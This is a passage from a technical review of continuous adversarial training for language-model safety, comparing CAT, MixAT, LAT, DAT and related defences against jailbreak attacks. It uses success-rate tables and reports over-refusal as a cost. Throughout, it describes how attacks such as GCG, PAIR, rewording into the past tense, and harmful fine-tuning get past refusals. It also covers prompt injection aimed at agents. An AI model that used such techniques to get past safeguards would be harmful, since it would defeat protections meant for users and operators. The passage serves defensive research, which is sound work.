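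| | MixAT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.5 | 5 | 15 | 74.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | none | 25 | 45 | 47.5 | 67.5 | 22.5 | 47.5 | 82.5 | 90 | 98.0 |
| | CAT, retrained | 0 | 30 | 47.5 | 70 | 0 | 7.5 | 5 | 82.5 | 48.4 |
| | LAT, released | 2.5 | 22.5 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 40 | 63.6 |
| | LAT, retrained | 2.5 | 30 | 20 | 37.5 | 0 | 17.5 | 52.5 | 67.5 | 84.4 |
| | MixAT | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 22.5 | 0 | 25 | 40.0 |
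| Qwen2.5-14B | none | 15 | 57.5 | 75 | 82.5 | 37.5 | 70 | 100 | 100 | 99.2 |
| | CAT, retrained | 2.5 | 30 | 62.5 | 72.5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 92.5 | 52.4 |
| | LAT, retrained | 2.5 | 30 | 30 | 42.5 | 0 | 27.5 | 2.5 | 75 | 78.8 |
| | MixAT | 0 | 0 | 5 | 7.5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 15 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | none | 10 | 60 | 87.5 | 97.5 | 17.5 | 70 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 |
| | CAT, retrained | 0 | 27.5 | 40 | 65 | 0 | 12.5 | 0 | 82.5 | 42.0 |
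| | MixAT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 7.5 | 0 | 7.5 | 47.2 |

CAT again blocked most GCG and AutoDAN attacks, including on models more than four times as large as any in the 2024 study. It was just as effective against human-written templates, which had worked every time on three of the four undefended models. It was less effective against attacks that reword the whole request, and on Llama 3 it made essentially no difference to PAIR or TAP. These attacks are why the combined rates are so high even though four of the seven columns are close to zero. Mistral-7B, which Dékány's group reported separately, did worse still. After CAT, GCG broke it 37.5% of the time and human-written templates 32.5%, and the ALO-ASR was 95%.

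Models trained with CAT may also share weak points. Dékány's group took the prompts that TAP and PAIR had generated against Zephyr with CAT and tried them on Llama 3 with and without CAT. With CAT, Llama 3 gave harmful answers to 47.5% of the TAP prompts and 45% of the PAIR prompts. Without CAT, the rate was 22.5% for both. The two CAT models were trained on the same harmful requests and the same stock apology, which could have left them with the same gaps, but the test covered only 40 requests, too few to be sure.

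The contrast between GCG and PAIR may come from what each attack optimises. GCG searches for text that makes the model begin its answer with a stock phrase of agreement, which HarmBench supplies for each request. PAIR relies on that phrase much less. In a small test in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, which Xhonneux and Schwinn co-authored, models trained with CAT, LAT and circuit breakers gave the agreeing phrase an extremely low probability even when the request was harmless, probably because similar phrases appeared in their training data as answers to avoid. Some of CAT's resistance to GCG could therefore be resistance to this kind of opening. The test measured only probabilities, so it doesn't show how much better GCG would do with a different target phrase.

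CAT also causes more over-refusal than it appeared to in 2024. The released Zephyr model answered 97.5% of the 40 plain requests in Xhonneux's Harmless set, but only about half of XSTest. Yu and colleagues reported a 96.6% answer rate for Llama 3 with CAT on 100 risky-sounding requests, but they trained it on different data.

### Why PAIR's success rate changed

In the 2024 paper, PAIR succeeded 10% of the time against Zephyr with CAT. Dékány's group tested the released model and got 42.5%. For R2D2, the success rate fell from 60% in the 2024 paper's table (40% in its text) to 7.5%. A stronger version of PAIR could explain the rise for CAT but not the fall for R2D2.

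The final judge is an unlikely cause of the difference, since both groups used the HarmBench classifier. They also used similar requests, taking the first 40 in the HarmBench test set, although Dékány's group skipped any about copyright. The attack settings are harder to compare because the settings appendix by Xhonneux and colleagues covers training but not PAIR. Dékány's group ran PAIR as 20 parallel conversations of three rounds each.

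PAIR's success rate varied widely between runs. Dékány's group used it to attack the released Zephyr model three times, and it succeeded 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% of the time. The headline table uses the first run, which was the worst for CAT. If each request had the same independent chance of success in every run, rates of about 22% would typically vary by six or seven percentage points. The actual spread is much wider, so something probably affected many requests at once. The paper does not identify a cause, but one possibility is GPT-4o, the proprietary model that scored PAIR's attempts during the search and that its provider can update at any time.

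In a larger test, which gives a better estimate, PAIR broke the same model on 20.8% of 240 requests. The 2024 result of four successes in 40 has a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 24%, which includes 20.8%, so the two results are compatible. The 2024 figure was probably too low and the 2025 headline figure too high.

The choice of requests can reverse a ranking. On 40 harmful requests from XSTest instead of HarmBench, PAIR broke R2D2 87.5% of the time and never broke the released CAT model. Numerical precision also matters. Dékány's group normally trained and tested with weights rounded to 4 bits. When they trained and tested their own Zephyr version of CAT without this rounding, PAIR's success rate rose from 55% to 75% and the ALO-ASR from 67.5% to 90%.

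### What 40 requests can show

If an attack's true success rate is $p$, the chance that it fails on 40 independent requests is $(1-p)^{40}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/40}\approx 0.072$$

If an attack fails on all 40 requests, its true success rate could still be as high as 7% (the one-sided 95% confidence limit). For example, PAP, TAP and PAIR all failed on the 40 requests against Zephyr trained with MixAT, but on 240 requests they succeeded 2.5%, 1.7% and 4.5% of the time.

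Higher rates are even less precise. On Zephyr, the 95% interval is about 53% to 83% for CAT's ALO-ASR of 70%, and about 6% to 30% for MixAT's 15%. The intervals do not overlap, and the larger test, which left out GCG and the human-written templates, gave 56.2% for CAT and 6.7% for MixAT. MixAT is therefore clearly more robust than CAT on this model, but 56% is a better estimate of CAT's weakness than 70%.

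Testing more requests would take a lot of computation. Dékány's group left GCG out of the larger test because it would have taken six days on one A100 processor for each model. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* cites Xhonneux's 2024 paper as an example of a test on too small a sample. It calculates that even with 150 requests, if attacks succeed on half of them, the confidence interval for the success rate runs from 42% to 58%. Small software choices add to the uncertainty. In one experiment, GCG's success rate on Llama 3.1 ranged from 71% to 85% depending on the chat template, the filter for impossible tokens and the numerical precision.

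### The attempt to reproduce LAT

The LAT model that Sheshadri's group released for Llama 3 had an ALO-ASR of 40%, less than half that of the retrained CAT model. Dékány's group could not reproduce that result. The LAT model they trained with the official code scored 67.5%.

No LAT model was available for Zephyr, so Dékány's group trained two. One stayed close to the original model on MMLU and MT-Bench, but its score on ARC-Easy, another multiple-choice test, fell from 81.0% to 50.3%, and its ALO-ASR was still 97.5%. The other had an ALO-ASR of 52.5%, lower than CAT's, but scored 22.9% on MMLU, no better than guessing. The group found LAT hard to tune because any gain in robustness quickly made the model less useful. LAT can do better than this, as it did in the released Llama 3 model. It is less clear how well the method works when others apply it, and the result of comparing LAT with CAT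 depends heavily on which LAT model is used.

### MixAT's remedy

CAT searches a small ball around the embeddings of the original request. A reworded request uses different words and often has a different length, so it can lie far outside that ball. MixAT rewords the request first and then searches around the new version. If $\mathcal{R}(x)$ is the set of rewordings of request $x$, the permitted attacks are

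$$\{\,x'+\delta \;:\; x'\in\mathcal{R}(x),\ \|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon\,\}$$

The rewordings come from PAP, which has 40 persuasion strategies. About half of the training batches use them, and the rest use the original request, perturbed as in CAT. The loss has the same three terms as CAT's.

Other versions of the training show that combining rewordings and perturbations helps. Zephyr trained only on PAP rewordings, without perturbations, resisted PAP well, but GCG still succeeded 55% of the time and the model's ALO-ASR was 77.5%. DualAT, which used both kinds of attack but never on the same example, had an ALO-ASR of 22.5%, against 15% for MixAT. On Llama 3, the figures were 37.5% for DualAT and 25% for MixAT. CAT on MixAT's shorter training schedule had an ALO-ASR of 75%, which fell to 22.5% when only a tenth of the training used perturbed rewordings.

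MixAT used PAP in training, so its near-zero rates for PAP are weak evidence of how it handles unfamiliar attacks. TAP and PAIR are better tests, though like PAP they use a language model to reword the request. Two other attacks were less like the training data. BEAST, which adds a suffix, failed against both CAT and MixAT. An attack that fills the prompt with examples of compliance succeeded 8% of the time against Llama 3 trained with MixAT and never against Llama 3 trained with CAT.

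MixAT remains most vulnerable to GCG. On Llama 3, GCG succeeded against MixAT 22.5% of the time, three times as often as against CAT. The abstract puts MixAT's at-least-one attack success rate (ALO-ASR) below 20%, but the rate was 25% on Llama 3 and 52.5% on Mistral-7B. Adding GCG suffixes to a tenth of the training cut GCG's success rate to 2.5% on Zephyr, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5-14B, but training took about eight times as long.

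MixAT also makes models less useful. After MixAT training, Zephyr refused a quarter of the XSTest prompts, and the other three models in the table refused more than half. These figures are unstable, as three Zephyr models that differed only in their random seed answered between 62.8% and 88.4% of the prompts. On MT-Bench, Llama 3's score fell from 73.3 out of 100 to 65.7 with CAT and 55.6 with MixAT.

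Training Zephyr on two A100 processors took four hours with MixAT, at an estimated cost of \$11, and six hours and 40 minutes with CAT, at an estimated cost of \$20. MixAT was cheaper because it ran for 300 steps instead of 760, although each step took about 50% longer.

The results support CAT as a base to build on, since MixAT keeps CAT's perturbations and is much less robust without them. According to the abstract in the NeurIPS proceedings, continuous training has "effectiveness and generalization capabilities" but misses some of the weaknesses that text attacks exploit.

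### Repeated attempts and unreliable judges

Most of these tests collect one answer per prompt, generated by always taking the most probable next token. Real chatbots usually pick tokens partly at random, so an attacker can repeat a prompt and may get a different answer. If each answer has a 2% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 50 tries is 64%.

Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, found that adding repeated sampling to existing attacks raised their success rates by up to 37%, though this figure is not an estimate for CAT. Dékány's group tested sampling only on Llama 3 with MixAT, drawing ten answers per prompt. More randomness barely changed the average success rate but made at least one harmful answer more likely. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution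 Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, included repeated sampling in tests of CAT, LAT, circuit breakers and MixAT with GCG. They used a modified version of CAT without the loss cut-offs or the limit on perturbation size.

In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) made more attempts, trying 727 prompts from six attacks on each of 300 requests. They counted a request as broken if any prompt worked. Their 33 models included the released CAT versions of Zephyr, Llama 2 and Phi-3, as well as R2D2, LAT and circuit breakers. They tested whether quick tests could predict the result. Embedding attacks gave a good linear fit, with a correlation of up to 0.87, while plain harmful requests ranked the models best. This is much broader evidence of a link between continuous and discrete robustness than the 2024 correlation, which had four data points.

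With so many attempts, a judge's mistakes add up. A judge with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would wrongly mark about half of all requests as broken after 727 independent tries per request. Beyer and Schuchardt's group therefore required two judges to agree.

Judges can also miss harmful answers. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing an answer's style could raise the share of harmful answers a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with human labels and found that, under adversarial test conditions, the judges were on average no better than chance. It did not examine how adversarial training changes a model's answers, so the size of the error for CAT is unknown. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* compared two common judges on more than five million answers and found that the gap between their measured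 attack success rates varied by up to 24 points from model to model. Errors of that size could reverse the ranking of two defences with similar scores.

### Human testers, adaptive attacks and the case for simpler tests

The human-written templates in the MixAT study are fixed, whereas a person talking to a model can change approach after each refusal. In a 2024 study by Nathaniel Li and colleagues, people did this over several turns and jailbroke defended models more often than automated attacks did. The study tested defences including LAT and circuit breakers, but not CAT.

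An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence. PAIR and TAP respond to the model's answers, but Dékány's group did not redesign them to exploit CAT or MixAT. The general-purpose adaptive attack in the 2024 paper, which failed against CAT, was not designed for it either. CAT's results against text attacks therefore show how well it resists existing methods, and an attack designed specifically for CAT might do better.

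*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) explains why such tests may stay rare. Xhonneux, who helped invent CAT, and Casper, who helped invent LAT, both contributed to it. In research on image classifiers, outside researchers used adaptive attacks to break more than 50 published defences. Schwinn's group expect fewer such checks for language models, because attacks are expensive and need a lot of manual work. They also argue that tests using current automated attacks overestimate robustness, since human jailbreakers still outperform those attacks.

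They attribute much of the trouble to mixing two questions: whether an answer is harmful, and whether an attack can change the model's behaviour. People disagree about the first, which makes the second hard to measure. They propose narrower tests with clear outcomes. For example, researchers could train a model to keep a key secret unless it receives a hidden trigger, then see whether an attack can extract the key. No judge would have to decide what counts as harmful. They also call for open models, shared attack code and public leaderboards.

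Schwinn's group acknowledge that simple tests could draw attention away from real threats. People discovered without automated attacks that putting a request in the past tense or asking politely can get past a model's refusals. A secret-key test would make it easier to compare search algorithms such as GCG, but it might never have revealed CAT's weakness to rewording.

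## Why the method works, what it misses and how it was extended

Yu and colleagues had suggested that one reason training on numerical changes could protect a model against text attacks is that both kinds of attack can suppress the same internal refusal signal. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, looked for a proof.

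### A bound for a simplified model

Real language models are too complicated for such a proof, so Fu and Wang analysed a linear transformer, a much simpler one-layer model. Its prompt contains $N$ examples, each a list of numbers with a label. The labels follow a linear rule that changes from prompt to prompt, and the model has to infer the rule from the examples and use it to predict one more label. An embedding matrix first transforms each list of numbers, much as a language model turns tokens into embeddings.

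During training, the attack moves the embeddings of the examples, as in CAT. At test time, it moves the last few examples themselves, before the embedding step, which stands in for an adversarial suffix. Fu and Wang proved that

$$R\ \le\ \mathcal{O}\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+\mathcal{O}(1)$$

- $R$ is half the model's average squared error under the worst permitted test-time attack.
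- $M$ is the number of examples the attacker may change, and $\rho$ is how far each may move.
- $\epsilon$ is the radius of the embedding perturbations used in training.
- $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_d$ are the singular values of the trained embedding matrix, the factors by which it stretches its input in different directions. $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest, and $d$ is the size of an embedding, which must not exceed the size of the original input.
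- $\mathcal{O}$ hides constant factors.

A larger $\epsilon$ increases the denominator and so lowers the limit on the error. If the matrix has two singular values, 1 and 2, the fraction without the factor for the attack is 17 with $\epsilon=0$, 8.5 with $\epsilon=1$ and 1 with $\epsilon=2$. The limit is also lower when the singular values are closer together. If both were 1.5, the fraction at $\epsilon=1$ would be about 1.7 instead of 8.5.

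This is an upper bound, so a lower value does not guarantee a lower error. It also includes a constant that no choice of $\epsilon$ can reduce. In Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model, every prediction shrinks to zero as $\epsilon$ grows if the embedding matrix is fixed. No attack can change such a prediction, but the model is useless, like a chatbot that refuses everything. In practice the matrix is not fixed, and if training enlarges all its singular values in proportion to $\epsilon$, the fraction does not fall.

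The proof also replaces the training loss with a surrogate, an upper limit on the true loss that is easier to minimise. Its test-time attack slightly shifts numbers at the end of the prompt, whereas GCG swaps whole tokens and PAIR rewrites the entire request. The theory therefore fits suffix attacks, where CAT does well, better than rewording, where it often does badly.

### ER-CAT and the cost in usefulness

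The bound favours similar singular values, so Fu and Wang penalised the spread of these values by adding $\beta\sum_i(\sigma_i-\bar{\sigma})^2$ to CAT's loss, where $\bar{\sigma}$ is the mean singular value. They call this method ER-CAT, for embedding-regularised CAT.

They tested six models on 100 harmful requests, trying each jailbreak prompt five times and averaging the results. They measured usefulness with AlpacaEval, which has a judge model compare each answer with one from Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and corrects for length. A win rate of 50% means equal quality. Each cell gives the percentages for the original model, CAT and ER-CAT, in that order.

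| Model | AlpacaEval win rate | GCG success | PAIR success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 76.86 / 36.66 / 65.13 | 84.6 / 12.6 / 16.4 | 64.4 / 7.8 / 16.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 90.96 / 15.76 / 29.09 | 74.6 / 7.4 / 7.6 | 56.0 / 12.2 / 16.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 86.70 / 67.51 / 65.76 | 41.0 / 23.6 / 15.6 | 24.2 / 13.4 / 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.99 / 45.71 / 29.74 | 11.2 / 3.4 / 2.4 | 41.8 / 5.0 / 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.14 / 77.07 / 74.06 | 71.2 / 20.6 / 16.8 | 46.2 / 15.2 / 13.6 |
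| Gemma 2B | 63.96 / 41.75 / 40.37 | 41.8 / 18.0 / 16.0 | 21.0 / 4.4 / 3.6 |

Compared with CAT, ER-CAT did not improve both usefulness and resistance to these two attacks on any of the six models. Vicuna and Mistral became more useful but easier to break, and the other four became harder to break but less useful. Some of these trade-offs were still favorable. Vicuna's win rate rose by 28 points, while GCG's success rate rose by 4 points and PAIR's by 8. But Llama 3.1's win rate fell by 16 points, while each attack's success rate fell by only about one point.

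It is also unclear how much of this comes from the penalty. Fu and Wang gave the adversarial part of the loss a weight of 0.5 in CAT but 0.1 in ER-CAT. The lower weight alone could make a model more useful and less robust, the pattern seen in Vicuna. They varied $\beta$ between 0.2 and 1.0 on two models and found no clear trend. They did not report results for ER-CAT with the lower weight and no penalty, which would have separated the two effects.

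The more important result may be that plain CAT lowered every model's win rate by at least 14 points. Mistral's fell from 90.96% to 15.76%. The 2024 paper had claimed that CAT maintained utility, although in its own tests Mistral's MT-Bench score fell from 6.7 to 5.8 out of ten. The two measures differ less than they seem to, because a win rate can drop steeply if many answers go from slightly better than the rival's to slightly worse. Fu and Wang also trained a newer version of Mistral with their own settings, including looser loss cut-offs meant to preserve usefulness.

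A separate test found a more moderate drop in performance. Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Personality Alignment*, report that CAT reduced Llama 3's MT-Bench score from 7.9 to 6.9 and its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 75.4% to 67.7%. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell only from 63.0% to 60.5%, so "maintained utility" fairly describes the multiple-choice results but not the quality of longer answers.

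### Too few kinds of request

Le's group also found that CAT worked better against suffix attacks than against rewording attacks. On Llama 3, CAT cut GCG's success rate from 27% to 1%, but PAIR's barely changed, from 25% to 26%. On Llama 2, CAT raised the success rates of two rewording attacks, PAIR from 15% to 37% and TAP from 21% to 34%.

Hu and colleagues, including Stephan Günnemann and Leo Schwinn from the CAT paper, traced this kind of failure to the training data. Ideally, training would minimise the worst-case loss averaged over all the harmful requests people might write. CAT handles the worst case around each training request well, but it trains on only a small, fixed set of requests, so putting a harmful request in the past tense or translating it can still get a harmful answer.

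Their remedy is distributional adversarial training (DAT), which generates more varied prompts and then applies CAT to them. The prompts come from a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, whereas an ordinary language model only continues from left to right. Hu's group gave the diffusion model the beginning of a harmful answer and had it fill in prompts that might have led there. They generated 1,000 candidates for each harmful behaviour in the HarmBench training set, tested them on the model they wanted to defend, and kept the 16 most effective for each behaviour, for a total of 1,600 prompts.

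They also proved a bound on the error from using generated prompts. Let $R_{\text{true}}$ be the average worst-case loss over real prompts and $R_{\text{diff}}$ the average over generated ones. If the loss always lies between $-B$ and $B$, then

$$|R_{\text{true}}-R_{\text{diff}}|\le 2B\eta$$

Here $\eta$ is the average total variation distance between the real and generated prompts for a given harmful answer, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. At $\eta=1$ the bound is uninformative, because two averages between $-B$ and $B$ cannot differ by more than $2B$. The bound is useful only if $\eta$ is small, which Hu's group assumed but did not measure. It also applies to the generator's full output, not to the 16 prompts that survived selection, and the loss has no automatic limit $B$ because Hu's group removed CAT's cut-offs. The bound supports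 the general idea of using a better generator but guarantees little about the trained models.

The table shows their results, in per cent, on 100 requests from JailbreakBench, another standard set. Best-of-N makes 1,000 randomly scrambled or recapitalised copies of a request, and "Direct" samples 1,000 answers to the original. Inpainting uses prompts from a diffusion model. "Any attack" is the share of requests for which at least one of the five attacks worked. The XSTest figures are comparable only within this table, since undefended Llama 3 scored 98% in the MixAT study and 66% here.

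| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Direct | Inpainting | Any attack | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | none | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| | CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| | LAT | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 |
| | Circuit breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 13 | 92 | 94 | 67.2 |
| | MixAT with GCG | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| | Generated prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
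| | DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | none | 92 | 45 | 98 | 27 | 99 | 100 | 74.8 |
| | CAT | 9 | 14 | 11 | 0 | 92 | 93 | 54.4 |
| | MixAT with GCG | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 75 | 38.8 |
| | DAT | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 14 | 18 | 46.4 |

DAT has a large lead in the combined column, but on Llama 3 almost all of it comes from the inpainting attack, which uses the same technique that produced DAT's training prompts. The other four attacks together succeeded on 13% to 17% of requests with CAT and 8% to 18% with DAT, so there is no clear difference between the two methods. MixAT may be better than both against those attacks. The case for DAT is stronger on Qwen, where it did better than CAT against GCG, PAIR and Best-of-N.

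Inpainting is nevertheless a serious attack. Prompts it produced for Llama 3 also worked on other models far more often than GCG's did, which suggests that they exploit weaknesses that aren't specific to one model. But Hu's group did not test past-tense or translated requests in this comparison, so DAT's effect on the failures that motivated it is still unknown.

They made the same changes to CAT and DAT, including a new loss for preserving ordinary behaviour, so the two are comparable. PAIR ran as a single conversation of 20 rounds. This was a smaller search than in the MixAT study, which may be one reason it broke CAT much less often here.

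Two further experiments show what each half of DAT contributes. Training on the generated prompts without CAT's embedding perturbations protected Llama 3 against inpainting, but Best-of-N still succeeded 88% of the time, so the perturbations also contribute to DAT's robustness. The number and quality of prompts mattered as well. In a separate series of runs, going from one prompt per behaviour to 16 cut inpainting's success rate from 54% to 22%. Training on the 16 least effective candidates instead of the best 16 gave a success rate of 61%, worse than training on a single effective prompt.

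Le's group, by contrast, used no harmful requests. They applied latent adversarial training to 66 statements about personality, teaching the model to agree with descriptions of conscientiousness and disagree with descriptions of malice. Training took 5 to 10 minutes, compared with 5 to 11 hours for CAT. On Llama 3, PAIR's success rate fell to 3% and the model still answered 99% of ordinary harmless requests. But it refused 97.3% of a set of harmless requests designed to look harmful, so its robustness may be due in large part to a general tendency to avoid sensitive subjects. On Llama 2, the same method barely improved robustness.

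### Giving hard examples more weight

WARDEN, a method from Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, keeps CAT's requests and perturbations and changes how the losses are combined. CAT takes a plain average, in which a few dangerous examples can disappear among many easy ones. WARDEN gives example $i$, with loss $L_i$, the weight

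$$w_i=\frac{e^{L_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{L_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how heavily the method weights hard examples. Take two examples with losses 1 and 3. At $T=1$, the weights are 0.12 and 0.88, so the harder example dominates the update. At $T=10$, they are 0.45 and 0.55, so the update is close to a plain average.

Zhang's group derived these weights from a worst case in which an opponent shifts weight between training examples to make the loss as large as possible, within a limit on how far the weights may move from equal. The temperature is the sum of a fixed constant $\kappa$ and a variable $\lambda$. One version of WARDEN learns $\lambda$ along with the model, and the other recalculates the best value at every step. Holding $\lambda$ fixed worked badly. In one test on Mistral, it raised CAPO's average attack success rate to 53.6%, from 44.1% without WARDEN.

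The table shows, in per cent, the average success rate of four attacks on 40 HarmBench requests, then the share of 40 harmless requests that each model answered. Zhang's group retrained the baseline models with the public code.

| Model | Base method | Attack success: base / learned λ / recalculated λ | Harmless answered: base / learned λ / recalculated λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | CAT | 7.5 / 3.9 / 6.3 | 90 / 100 / 97.5 |
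| Mistral-7B | CAT | 10.0 / 5.6 / 5.8 | 100 / 95 / 95 |
| Llama 2 7B | CAT | 10.6 / 7.8 / 6.5 | 97.5 / 97.5 / 97.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | CAT | 6.3 / 0 / 4.5 | 100 / 65 / 100 |
| Zephyr-7B | CAPO | 22.6 / 19.8 / 12.1 | 97.5 / 55 / 47.5 |
| Mistral-7B | CAPO | 44.1 / 38.6 / 20.6 | 97.5 / 95 / 95 |
| Llama 2 7B | CAPO | 0 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 85 / 97.5 / 97.5 |

The best result is CAPO on Mistral, where WARDEN more than halved the attack success rate with almost no extra refusals. CAPO also improved on Zephyr, but the model refused about half the harmless requests. Refusals also help explain the perfect score on Llama 3, which refused 35% of harmless requests. WARDEN's gains over CAT are more modest, and with 40 requests, some are a difference of only a few successful attacks.

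The attacks were a weak test. They were direct requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG, but not PAIR or TAP, against which CAT had done badly. Undefended Llama 3 had an average attack success rate of only 5%, lower than the retrained CAT model's 6.3%. Human-written jailbreaks broke it only 7.5% of the time and GCG 10%, far less often than in the MixAT study. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that giving more weight to a dataset's hard examples does not guarantee protection against very different attacks. DAT is meant to fill that gap, and since WARDEN only changes how losses are combined, the two methods could in principle work together.

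### Flags, repairs and prompt injection

Xhonneux had by then tried a different kind of defence. In *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) argue that adversarial training requires too large a change in a model's behaviour, because the model has to replace a harmful answer with an entirely different one, which somewhat weakens its abilities. They instead trained models to insert a special "red flag" token whenever an answer is harmful or about to become so, and to leave the rest unchanged. The company running the model can monitor the token's probability and block the answer before the user sees it.

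They used CAT as a baseline on Llama 3.2 3B. At about equal usefulness, CAT was much weaker than their method when the attacker wrote the start of the answer or removed the model's refusal direction. But they counted a flag as a successful defence even if the model went on to answer. That makes sense for a company that controls access to its model, but not for a model that people run themselves, since they can ignore the flag.

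Xhonneux's group found another use for CAT in the same paper. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model, and an attacker can use this service to train away the model's safety behaviour with about 100 harmful examples. The group stored the changes made by CAT as a separate set of LoRA weights and added them back after such an attack, which restored much of the lost robustness. Adding both CAT's weights and the red flag weights also worked, and gave the operator an adjustable threshold, which CAT alone lacks.

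Training with continuous attacks has so far been less successful against prompt injection, in which a web page or email contains instructions meant to take over an AI agent that reads it. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) inserted ten embeddings into the injected text, which CAT does not do, and optimised them before each training update. In six versions tested on Llama 3.1 8B, a set of fixed injections still worked 2.2% to 7.0% of the time, compared with 98.1% against the undefended model and 1.8% after ordinary training on fixed text templates. One of the six versions also lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder variant of MMLU, from 46.5% to 25.9%.

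Chen's group therefore trained on text attacks. The loss of accuracy supports that choice, but the attack success rates give it little support. With the same loss function, fixed injections succeeded 2.3% of the time after training on text attacks, no better than the result for the best continuous versions. Training on text attacks showed an advantage only against an adaptive attack with up to 800 attempts, whose success rate fell from 100% to 29.2%. Chen and colleagues did not report testing the continuous versions against an adaptive attack.
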